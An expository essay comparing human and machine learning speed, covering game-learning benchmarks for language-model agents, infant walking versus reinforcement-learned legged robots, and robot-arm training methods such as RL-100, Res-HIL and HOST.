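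ARC Prize acknowledges another limitation, which is that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. If an action always has the same effect in the same situation, an agent can learn a rule from one good observation, and a correct program can predict the outcome of a long plan perfectly. Rudakov and colleagues say that their search would fail in a game with randomness or hidden information. Physical machines, such as the joystick robot, have to cope with both. A high ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore good evidence that an agent can discover exact rules quickly, but weak evidence of how fast it would learn to control a body.

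### Getting better with practice

ARC-AGI-3 measures how players do the first time they encounter a game, and half of all human attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. People also get better at a game over days of playing it. An agent can improve this way without changing its network only if it keeps a record of earlier games and uses it well. Three studies from 2026 tested whether agents do so.

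Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the test, called EBR-bench. The models played the part up to 30 times; one playthrough takes people two to four hours. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could use the earlier ones to experiment.

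The three models' scores did not improve and stayed far below that of an expert human, who had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. Their clearest weakness was handling "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which left them about 8 rounds a day instead of 15.

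The agents also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch counted 32 basic types of deck, but each agent used a single type in at least half of its practice runs. Even with a strategy guide written by an experienced player, the agents gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch later reported a larger effect from a more detailed guide.

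The only human data in this comparison comes from one expert's near-perfect playthrough, and Epoch AI only guesses that beginners would reach between 0 and 8 objectives. The test shows that these models didn't learn from practice, but it doesn't measure how fast people do.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) did record how people's play changed. The study used three games in which the obvious move is often a poor one: Othello, Four in a Row and CircleCat, where the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few moves later. The team rated every possible move with a solver or a search program, then measured how often players avoided the obvious move when it was clearly bad.

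The 32 participants, who included master's and doctoral students, each played one of the games at least 11 times. Most made better choices as they went on. All nine CircleCat players got better at closing off escape routes, and 10 of 11 Othello players chose better moves in critical positions.

The agents used four methods that let a language model rewrite its own strategy or store lessons between games. Their choices sometimes improved for a while and then got worse. One CircleCat agent had written itself sound advice about sealing shared exits early, but it still let the cat escape through the top edge. It added to its advice, and in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell. Guo and colleagues compare methods rather than language models, so their study provides little evidence of how the newest models would do.

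The human improvement was also modest. People were choosing better moves, but the median player's win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and didn't change in the other two games.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found clear learning in agents in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Players get a goal and a list of possible actions, and play each game five times, or ten if it is especially hard. Using OpenCode, a coding harness, the team tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and the older GPT-5 Mini. They also tested some of the models in other set-ups. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without code or AI tools.

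In the table, 100 is a reference score, which in most games is the best possible score. "Gain" is the average score of the last few attempts minus the average score of the first few.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
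| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no record of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The two rows for Opus 5, with and without a record of its earlier attempts, are the best evidence that the agents learned from experience. The model gained 11.4 points with the record and lost 5.1 without it. The leading agents also improved about twice as much as the average student.

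The best agents did far better than the average student. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any agent, but that comparison favours the humans. The top row uses the most successful of 21 to 30 students for each game, so it may combine 20 different people, while an agent's peak is the average of its best scores in three runs.

These results differ sharply from Epoch's. No model appears in both tests, and most of the Learn2Play Bench models are newer, which might explain the difference. But even GPT-5 Mini gained 9 points, so the games probably matter too. Learn2Play games always respond to the same actions in the same way, and half of them repeat exactly from one attempt to the next. An agent can improve at the games that repeat by repeating the actions that worked, without learning why they worked.

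To test for this, Li and colleagues compared the ten games whose details normally change between attempts with versions that stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by 2.2 when characters or menus changed and the rules stayed the same. Opus 5's gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, weaker agents sometimes kept picking the same menu position after the dishes changed.

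The agents also tended to settle on a plan too early. In games that repeat exactly, their successive attempts were more alike than those of the three best students. After a drop in score, those students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents running on Opus 5. In GemForge, a game about combining gems into more valuable ones, Opus 5 once concluded from a failed combination that it should never combine third-tier gems. It then repeated a plan that scored 426 points when 791 were possible.

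## Learning to walk: infants and legged robots

Someone learning to walk can't pause to decide what to do, as a player can in a turn-based puzzle game, because they keep falling while they think. Infants learn to walk through a great deal of practice. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, filmed infants during free play and found that 12- to 19-month-olds averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour.

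### How much infants practise

*Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) describes a study in which researchers filmed 151 infants for an hour each in a playroom. The average infant covered 701 metres, though infants were moving only 32.3% of the time. At that rate, a toddler would take roughly 14,000 steps and fall roughly 100 times in six hours, about half a waking day. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day.

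The main phase of learning to balance lasts three to six months after an infant starts walking alone, according to *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, and fine-tuning takes several more years. The number of steps in those first months is therefore somewhere between these two estimates:

9,000 steps × 90 days = 810,000 steps

14,000 steps × 180 days = 2,520,000 steps

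At 100 falls a day, the infant would also fall 9,000 to 18,000 times. These totals are rough because infants take more steps and fall less as they gain experience, so an average across ages probably overstates steps and understates falls in the first weeks. The number of steps also depends on the setting. Adolph and Chodosh (2019) report about 4,000 an hour when the caregiver wasn't playing with the child.

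It is also hard to say when the practice begins. *Can slow and (un)steady still win the race?* describes how leg movements start around the 14th week of pregnancy and how newborns make stepping movements. Most infants take their first unsupported steps at about 10 to 14 months, after they have learned to roll, crawl and stand. Nobody knows how much of this earlier movement an infant needs before it can walk.

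Hours of movement are easier to compare than steps, because a robot's environment step may last a twentieth of a second and isn't equivalent to an infant's footstep. If infants move for 32.3% of the time, the two estimates above come to roughly 110 and 350 hours of movement.

Infants spend little of that time walking in a straight line. They curve, double back, step sideways and stop, even when nothing is in their way. Franchak (2026) recorded infants at home with wearable sensors and found that more of the older infants' bouts in a position lasted less than a minute.

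In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) tested whether such variety helps. They couldn't control what infants practise all day, so they trained simulated humanoid robots to play soccer. One team practised on an hour-long course made from infants' recorded paths, and other teams practised on lines, circles or squares. The infant-trained team beat each of the others over 1,000 matches.

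The test favoured varied practice, since soccer players have to turn and stop. The robots also started with a stable walk that engineers had designed, and training adjusted only 25 of its settings. The result is decent evidence that varied practice prepares a walker for varied tasks, but we can't learn much from it about how infants first find their balance.

### Learning on the robot itself

A robot that learns to walk from scratch also has to fall, which can damage it and take up someone's time, so many teams avoided training on real hardware. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) showed that avoiding it could be unnecessary by training the A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, directly on the ground it had to cross.

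The A1 learned to walk on foam tiles in all four runs, each time in fewer than 20,000 actions. At 20 actions a second, that is about 17 minutes of experience, and each session took about 20 minutes in total. Learning from scratch each time, the robot took about as long on a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark.

At first, the robot mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward, and after ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait.

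The algorithm was a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), in which the policy learns to choose actions that a second network, the critic, rates highly. Like DQN, SAC reuses stored experience. The standard version updates the critic once per action, but Smith and colleagues updated it 20 times per action.

As with BBF on Atari, making so many updates on so little data risks overfitting. The team countered this mainly with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale. In simulation, SAC with 20 updates and no safeguard against overfitting needed about 30,000 actions to reach the target speed. Several different safeguards reduced that number, so using one mattered more than which one was used.

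The updates also had to fit into the 0.05 seconds between actions. The team's final program was fast enough for 120 actions a second on a laptop. A version of the same algorithm in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, reached only 7.5, so the robot would have had to learn in pauses between attempts.

The policy started with no gait to copy, but the engineers had narrowed the search by limiting each joint to a small range around a standing pose. Without this limit, the simulated robot made no progress. The team also worked out many of the settings in simulation before running the real robot.

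An attempt ended when the robot's body tipped by more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy from an earlier project then put the robot back on its feet. The 20 minutes therefore don't include learning to stand up after a fall. People also lifted the robot back when it reached the edge of the training area.

A simple reward gave the robot the full amount for any forward speed between the target and twice the target, less for other speeds, and a small penalty for turning. An early version measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing, so the robot dived onto its head, which counted as moving forward fast. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

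In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave an A1 a harder start, on its back with its feet in the air and with no policy to reset it. Their algorithm, Dreamer, learns a world model from the robot's stored experience and trains the policy on 16-step sequences predicted by that model. It makes thousands of these predictions in parallel while the robot keeps moving.

The robot rolled off its back within five minutes and learned to stand about 20 minutes later. After an hour, it could walk forward at the target speed by pronking, a gait in which all four legs push off together. That hour of real experience included about 72,000 actions, not counting imagined ones.

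The robot also had a staged reward with five parts. It earned reward first for having its body upright, then for bringing its hips, shoulders and knees into a standing pose, and finally for moving forward. Each part counted only while the robot scored at least 0.7 on the ones before it, so the engineers had in effect set the order in which it learned.

Standard SAC learned to roll over but not to stand or walk in the same test. But Smith and colleagues got a modified SAC to walk in a third of the time, though from an easier start, so standard SAC's failure isn't strong evidence that a robot needs a world model. The walking result in *DayDreamer* also comes from a single training run.

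### Learning in simulation

Simulated robots can fall without damage, and thousands of them can practise at once. But a policy trained in simulation may work less well on a real robot, because no simulator gets friction, weight and motor response exactly right, and the policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

Engineers deal with this by randomising the simulator's physics, a technique called domain randomisation. The agent then looks for a policy π that does well on average across many versions of the simulator:

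J(π) = average over e of Return(π, e)

Here, e is one random set of physical conditions, such as a slippery floor and a heavy body. If the range of conditions is wide enough, the real robot should behave like one more simulated version. But a wider range makes learning harder, because the policy has to work in conditions it can't observe directly.

In their 15-minute humanoid training, Seo and colleagues varied mass, friction, how strongly the motors responded and the delay before each action took effect. They also pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. PPO did poorly in the harder version, while the team's own algorithms, which reuse stored experience, still learned quickly.

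The team kept the reward to fewer than ten terms, although similar projects often use more than 20. The robots earned reward for matching a commanded speed and direction, lifting their feet to a suitable height and staying up. They lost reward for jerky movements, leaning and extreme poses. To avoid discouraging early exploration, these penalties started small and grew as the robots learned to stay up longer. A fifth of the commands were to stand still, because otherwise a robot may learn to keep stepping on the spot.

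Teacher-student training makes it easier to handle conditions a robot cannot sense directly. A teacher policy learns first, with access to information only the simulator has, such as the exact shape of the ground. A student policy then learns to choose the same actions from the sensor readings a real robot would have. The teacher can learn to walk without having to infer the hidden conditions, and the student has a correct action to copy at every step.

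In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained the same student network with and without a teacher, and it failed to learn to balance and walk without one. They also adjusted the terrain to the robot's current ability. When they chose terrain at random instead, success rates fell because the robot often failed early on ground that was too hard and learned little from the attempt.

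Training the teacher and student separately usually wastes the teacher's experience, because the student gathers its own from scratch. In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained both at once. As the teacher walks, the simulator records its exact state and the noisy readings a student would receive. The teacher learns from the exact states, and the student from the noisy readings of the same moments.

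The student's training combines two aims:

student's loss = difference from the teacher's action + loss based on the teacher's critic

The added term favours actions that the teacher's critic rates highly. The student never needs to act in the simulator during training, so it adds no simulated experience to the total. A possible weakness is that the student learns only from situations the teacher reaches, and its own mistakes may lead it into others.

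Researchers have since applied the method to a tall two-legged robot. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the robot crossed sand, soggy grass, gravel, slopes and stairs, including surfaces that weren't part of its training. The university, describing its own work, also says the method is faster and cheaper than the leading alternatives. Video clips from Wu, Nal and colleagues (2025), who continued the project, show the robot carrying a load and recovering from pushes, but not how often it fell.

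### Adjusting to a new load or surface

A policy that has to work on both ice and concrete may settle on a gait that is safe on both surfaces but not good on either. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) lets the gait change with the conditions. During training, the simulator provides the physical conditions to one network, which compresses them into a short list of numbers, z. The walking policy learns to use z when it chooses each action.

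The real robot has no direct access to those conditions, so another network, φ, estimates z from the robot's recent states x and actions a:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If the legs move less than usual in response to the same commands, for example, the robot may be carrying a load. The network only has to estimate how the policy should change its behaviour, not how heavy the load is, so it can treat two causes alike if they call for the same correction.

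Neither network's weights change during this process. The robot needs only a short history of its own movement, with no new reward or trial and error, so it can adjust within seconds. This works only if φ handles both stumbles and smooth walking, so Kumar and colleagues trained it while the simulated robot walked using φ's own estimates, which were random at first and caused many mistakes.

A two-legged robot has less room for such errors. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) added another round of training for Cassie in which the walking policy learned to work with imperfect estimates. Cassie then walked on foam, slippery surfaces and rough ground, and towed a load, with no further training on the real machine. It also handled some terrain beyond what it had met in simulation. It had no cameras, though, so it couldn't prepare for an obstacle before touching it.

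A damaged leg is likely to be harder to adapt to. If training included weak motors, the same kind of network might recognise a weak motor and compensate for it. But a broken leg might need a gait that the policy never learned, and estimating the conditions better wouldn't teach it that gait. Smith and colleagues note more generally that policies trained in simulation are limited to the situations their designers thought to include.

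Further learning on the real robot is slower but less limited. After the hour of training in *DayDreamer*, the team began knocking the robot over with a large pole. Within ten minutes, it learned to withstand light pushes or quickly get back up after hard ones. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' robot, it adapted by changing its networks.

Infants' skills can also fail to carry over to a new situation. In one laboratory test, experimenters placed newly walking infants in a crawling position at the top of a steep slope. Weeks earlier, as experienced crawlers, the infants had slid down such slopes safely. Now, about half the time, they stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and an experimenter had to catch them.

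The infants had learned to deal with slopes as crawlers and had to learn again as walkers. But the test measured their judgement about whether to walk, not how quickly they could change their gait, so the results aren't directly comparable with the robots' adjustment within seconds. An experienced adult who puts on a heavy rucksack usually adjusts within a few steps.

### What makes the comparison unequal

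The table lists real-world training time alongside the amount of experience. Both figures for Kumar and colleagues' robot come from Smith and colleagues.

| Learner | What it learned | Wall-clock time | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | Varied everyday walking | 3 to 6 months | About 110 to 350 hours of movement |
| A1, Smith and colleagues | Walking forward on one surface | 20 minutes | 17 minutes, real |
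| A1, *DayDreamer* | Rolling over, standing, walking forward | 1 hour | 1 hour, real |
| ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues | Slopes, stairs and obstacles | Under 20 minutes | About 34 days, simulated |
| A1, Kumar and colleagues | Walking on many surfaces | About a day | About 4.5 months, simulated |
| Humanoids, Seo and colleagues | Following commands on rough ground despite pushes | 15 minutes | Thousands of simulated robots; the main text gives no total |

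(Smith and colleagues put ANYmal's experience at 80 hours, but the settings of the run imply about ten times as much.)

By these estimates, infants move for roughly 400 to 1,200 times as long as the A1 on foam tiles did. In simulation, however, ANYmal used two to seven times as much experience as an infant, and Kumar and colleagues' A1 used 9 to 30 times as much. Whether robots learn to walk faster than people therefore depends heavily on the robot.

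An infant's body also changes during those months, so the infant has to keep adjusting to longer legs and a different balance, while a robot weighs the same throughout training. Infants probably also need some of that time to grow stronger, however efficiently they learn.

The robots learned from a reward that someone wrote to score every action. Infants get no points for keeping a straight back before they take their first step. Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants have a much less specific incentive, which is that walking gets them to more places. New walkers travelled farther and faster than experienced crawlers and fell about as often.

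The simulated robots also relied on physics software that people had already written and tested, whereas infants practise from the start in the real world, where they need to walk.

The learners differ most in what they can do afterwards. Smith and colleagues' A1 learned to walk forward on one kind of ground, and Seo and colleagues' humanoids went where they were commanded to go. Infants choose where to go and often change their minds. Adolph and Chodosh describe how a baby crossing a room may stop to pick a piece of lint off the carpet. The infants' playroom had toys, stairs and a small slide, and none of the robots in the table trained to find its own way around such a room.

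## Robot arms and hands: learning a task on real hardware

A legged robot that falls can get up and try again on the same floor, but a robot arm that fails often leaves its object out of reach, upside down or wedged against something else, and a person has to put it back before the next attempt. Practice on real hardware therefore takes human time as well as robot time. One way to avoid this is to practise only in simulation, an approach OpenAI took to an extreme with a robot hand that handles a Rubik's cube.

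### Thirteen thousand years of practice

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. They report roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, or 650 times the lifetime of a 20-year-old. At 12.5 actions a second, that is about five trillion actions. The simulations ran for several months on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, while 64 GPUs trained the policy.

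Through all this practice, the policy learned only to handle the cube. A standard solving program worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry out each one, either by giving the top face a quarter turn or by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

The 13,000 years also include training done while the team improved the simulator, adjusted the settings and changed the design of the network. When a new design couldn't use the old weights, they trained the new network to copy the old one instead of starting again. A single run with the final settings might have needed less training.

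Much of the practice was spent on domain randomisation, which was also used for the walking robots, but here the training program automatically widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times in a row. When engineers set the ranges manually, the policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The policy with the widest automatic ranges, which also trained for longer and on more machines, averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32 on the real hand.

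Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials. Small changes to the equipment also affected the results. An older policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand averaged 4 when the team reran it after modifying their set-up.

### Starting from demonstrations

A robot moving at random will rarely fold a towel, so many teams start with human demonstrations and use reinforcement learning to improve on them. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this in three stages for eight tasks.

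In the first stage, a person operates the robot by remote control and completes the task between 29 and 400 times. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, which is called imitation learning. It is a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise in several steps to produce an action. This lets it reproduce several ways of doing a task. A simpler network might average them and steer into an obstacle that half the demonstrations pass on the left and half on the right.

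A policy that only copies can't do much better than the people it copies. The second stage therefore applies reinforcement learning to recorded trials, while the robot stands still. Two networks learn from the recordings, one estimating the value of each situation and the other the value of each action in it. The difference between the two values is the advantage A, which is positive when an action is better than usual for that situation. The algorithm then makes such actions more probable, using the rule from PPO:

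objective = min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain in that round. RL-100 applies this rule to every noise-removal step, using the result of the finished action to train each step.

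The recordings contain little information about untried actions, and the networks can greatly overestimate the value of such actions. A learned model of the task therefore predicts how well the changed policy would perform, and the program keeps the change only if predicted performance improves by at least 5%. The robot then runs the improved policy and adds the new trials to the recordings. The policy learns to imitate this larger collection, and the second stage begins again.

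The third stage uses the same rule on new trials with the robot to remove the remaining rare failures. During both reinforcement learning stages, a second network learns to produce the finished action in one step instead of removing noise gradually, which can cut the delay before each action from about 100 milliseconds to 10.

In the table, "imitation only" refers to a similar diffusion policy trained without reinforcement learning. The hours include demonstrations and robot trials, but not the time computers spent training the networks.

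| Task | Demonstrations | Robot's own attempts | Hours | Imitation only | After recorded trials | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into a slot | 100 | 1,584 | 17.5 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| Knock down six small pins with a sliding stone | 100 | 462 | 6.5 | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pour nuts from a cup onto a plate | 64 | 870 | 9.3 | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Fold a crumpled towel | 400 | 1,550 | 24.5 | 68% | 94% | 100% |
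| Unscrew a nut and put it on a plate | 31 | 755 | 8 | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Place half an orange on a juicer | 80 | 1,392 | 24.5 | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Remove the squeezed orange | 29 | 389 | 7 | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Fold a cardboard box | 200 | 794 | 15.3 | 48% | 96% | 100% |

The hours add up to about 113. Lei and colleagues report under 100, which matches their figures only without the box task. The robot made about 7,800 attempts, or just under 1,000 per task. That would be a lot of practice for a person learning to put an orange on a juicer, but it is very little compared with the five trillion actions of the Rubik's cube hand.

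The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials. This total covers two versions of the policy, one that removes noise gradually and one that acts in a single step, each usually tested 50 times per task. A policy that fails 6% of the time would still succeed in 50 trials in a row about once in 22 attempts, so 50 successes don't rule out occasional failures. The evidence is stronger for the towel, which the single-step version folded in all 250 trials.

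Success fell when conditions changed. Without further training, the pouring robot succeeded 90% of the time with water instead of nuts, and the block-pushing robot 80% of the time with other objects on the table. When the team gave the pouring robot a differently shaped container, it reached only 60%, even after some extra training. (The team allowed one to three hours for such changes.)

The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing, although it hadn't trained there. This is good evidence that the policy can work for a long time in a new place, but hours alone don't give a failure rate. The robot pressed the juicer's lever by replaying a recorded movement, so that part of the job involved no learning.

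### Corrections during practice

HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, relies more on human help. It also starts with demonstrations, but a person then watches the robot practise and takes over when it is about to go wrong. The robot learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts. Lei and colleagues say the method achieved perfect success on varied tasks, including some that need two arms, but that its tests concentrated on short tasks and often limited how far the robot could turn its wrist.

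Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, tried HIL-SERL on a longer job, in which an arm has to route a cable around a post and then plug it into a socket. After 45 minutes of training, HIL-SERL had a success rate of 0%. Their own method, Res-HIL, keeps an imitation policy fixed and learns only what to add to its actions:

robot's action = imitation policy's action + learned correction

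The correction starts at zero, so at first the robot performs exactly as well as the imitation policy. When the person takes over, the difference between their action and the imitation policy's action becomes a target for the correction network. Res-HIL also lowers the reward for the three actions just before the takeover, by 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 from earliest to latest. These penalties are tiny next to the reward of 10 for finishing the task, but they mark roughly when the robot started to go wrong.

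The team compared the methods on inserting pegs into holes, fitting a lid into a vent, and the cable task. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for everything else.

| Method | Easy peg | Hard peg | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
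| HIL-SERL, 20 demonstrations | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL, 20 demonstrations | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The two cable columns show the same job with different camera views. With two cameras, both on the gripper, the robot couldn't see the post while it routed the cable. HIL-SERL therefore failed at only one kind of job in 45 minutes of training, and longer training might have changed the result. HIL-SERL had to learn the whole sequence, while Res-HIL started from a policy that already succeeded in at least about half of its attempts.

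A good starting policy wasn't enough on its own. The team also tested ResFiT, which learns corrections without human help. It started from 100 demonstrations but scored 0% on the cable, while a policy that only imitated the same number of demonstrations scored 80% or 92%. ResFiT's exploration had apparently made a working policy worse. Removing Res-HIL's direct training on human actions had a similar effect on the easy peg, where success was only 20% after 30 minutes.

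Res-HIL reduces the number of demonstrations more than it reduces human time. Collecting 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour, so collecting 20 should take about 12 minutes. Adding 45 minutes of supervised practice brings Res-HIL's total to about 57 minutes, almost as long as collecting all 100 demonstrations, but it produced a better policy. The time saved is clearer early in training. With three cameras, Res-HIL reached 92% after ten minutes of practice, or about 22 minutes in total.

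### A new skill from one video

In *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person only has to record one video of a task, and a two-armed robot then tries to do it without any change to its network's weights. Acquiring a skill took 29 seconds on average, because the robot could start as soon as the recording was ready.

It is difficult for a robot to copy a person in a video because the two look different and work at different speeds. HOST first estimates how much of the task the robot has completed and finds the same stage in the video. It then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next if the task continues as it does in the video, and chooses actions that would produce those images.

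Matching the stages more than doubled the network's success rate on new tasks, from 21% when it received the whole video at once to 45% when it received only the part at the same stage of the task. Giving it the part with the same relative timing raised the rate only to 29%. The complete system, which also learned to aim for what happens next in the video, succeeded 62% of the time.

Robots given only a written instruction did much worse, and the best model succeeded 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues also retrained such models on 50 remote-control demonstrations of each new task. This took 4 to 4.9 hours per task, and the best model still reached only 56%. Retraining also damaged older skills. On seven tasks the robots had already mastered, even the least affected model kept only 43% of its earlier performance. HOST avoids this loss because its weights stay the same.

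The 29 seconds exclude HOST's earlier training, which used 193,462 recorded robot trajectories from 229 tasks and 5,847 videos of people. If each robot trajectory lasted only 30 seconds, the trajectories would total about 1,600 hours. When the team left out the first stage of training, which pairs different robot recordings of the same task, the robot did poorly on new tasks. Its success rose steadily as they put more of the data back.

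The models that needed at least four hours had trained on the same robot trajectories, so it is reasonable to compare seconds with hours as the times two methods take to add a skill to an already trained robot. The comparison doesn't measure how fast a robot learns from nothing. People who copy a video also draw on earlier experience, though most adults could probably copy a simple household task successfully more than 62% of the time.

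The robot in HOST does not improve by repeating a task. It can store a video and reuse it, but its success rate stays about the same as with a new recording. The robots in RL-100 took hours to learn each task, but they used their failures to become more reliable.

### Learning quickly and working quickly

A robot that learns a task quickly may still perform it slowly. On the vent lid task, Res-HIL reached 50% success after ten minutes of practice, and HIL-SERL 10%. By the end of training, a successful attempt took Res-HIL 5.98 seconds and HIL-SERL 2.04 seconds. Res-HIL is probably slower because it favours small corrections, which keep it close to the slow pace of its demonstrations. HIL-SERL learns the whole movement and has more freedom to find a faster one.

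RL-100 trains most of its policies with a small penalty for every step, which rewards finishing sooner. One of the imitation policies took 65.1 seconds to fold the box, while the fastest RL-100 policy took 41.4. Some of the time saved came from better movements, since the number of actions fell from 1,266 to 832. The rest came from faster computing, including a network that produces an action in one computing step.

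Lei and colleagues also compared their robot with people on the block-pushing task. In the time the robot took to succeed 20 times, the expert who had recorded the demonstrations succeeded 17 times and a beginner 13 times. By then the robot had learned from 100 demonstrations and more than 1,500 attempts of its own. The beginner reached about two-thirds of the robot's pace with presumably far less practice.

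Both people operated the robot by remote control, which is slower than working by hand. Their commands take time to reach the robot, and their view may be delayed or incomplete. Lei and colleagues note that these delays encourage slow, cautious movements. Operators also can't move faster than the robot, and they usually can't feel whether an object is slipping. A hand with many joints is even harder to control. In the pouring task, 16 of the 22 numbers in each command are for the hand's joints.

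In the block-pushing task, the arm ends in a stick. A person using their hands could pick up the block, turn it and drop it into the slot. Comparing the policy with a person operating the same arm remotely is still useful, because it shows which of them controls the arm better. But someone deciding whether a robot could replace a worker at a bench needs to compare it with a worker using both hands.

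RL-100 also beat human players at the small bowling game. It succeeded in all 25 attempts, while they succeeded in 14. It had practised this one shot 462 times, and it isn't clear how much practice the players had.

### Who decides whether it worked

Atari games compute a score automatically, but most real tasks need a person to judge whether an attempt succeeded. In seven of RL-100's eight tasks, a person watched the robot and pressed a key when it finished correctly. Those seven tasks took about 82 hours of robot practice, in addition to 13.5 hours of demonstrations. Someone had to be there to judge the results and often to put the objects back, although Lei and colleagues describe the practice as autonomous. The total human labour was therefore probably several times the demonstration hours.

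The definition of success can also change the result. For the vent lid, Iavorskaia and colleagues required the robot to insert one edge and then the other, because forcing the lid in could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through. Its success rate was 84% under the strict rule and would have been 100% if those attempts had counted. Human judges can also make mistakes, as they did with a gripper that only appeared to grasp its object.

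A judgement that comes only at the end of an attempt is also a sparse reward. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC to reward progress along the way. It looks at two images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. For images i and i + Δt from a successful recording of T images, the correct answer during training is

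progress = Δt / (T − i)

For example, moving from image 20 to image 60 in a recording of 100 counts as 40/80, or half of the remaining task. Reversing the order of the images gives a negative value. The formula assumes that the person makes steady progress throughout a successful recording. This isn't true if they pause, so pairs of nearly identical images count as no progress.

VLAC trained on more than 4,000 hours of recordings, mostly of people. With its automatic rewards, robots improved from about 30% to about 90% success on four tasks within 200 attempts. When Zhai and colleagues added human help during practice, learning became about 50% more efficient and success rose to as much as 100%.

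### Putting things back

Resets are harder to automate than rewards. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn. Their system, FIND, usually leaves the objects where they are and looks for another task the robot can practise from there.

The robot has eight tasks in four pairs: putting a cube in a bowl or taking it out, stacking two cubes or unstacking them, opening or closing a drawer, and hanging up a mug or taking it down. Finishing one task therefore sets up another. An AI model uses images of the table to list the tasks that are possible. FIND then chooses among them at random, giving each a weight of 1 minus its recent success rate, with a minimum so that every possible task can still be chosen. If two tasks are possible and their recent success rates are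 50% and 90%, their weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the robot practises the weaker task five times as often.

The same AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges the result by comparing photographs from before and after the attempt. In a test, it agreed with human judges on all 100 pairs of photographs. It was 96% accurate at listing possible tasks.

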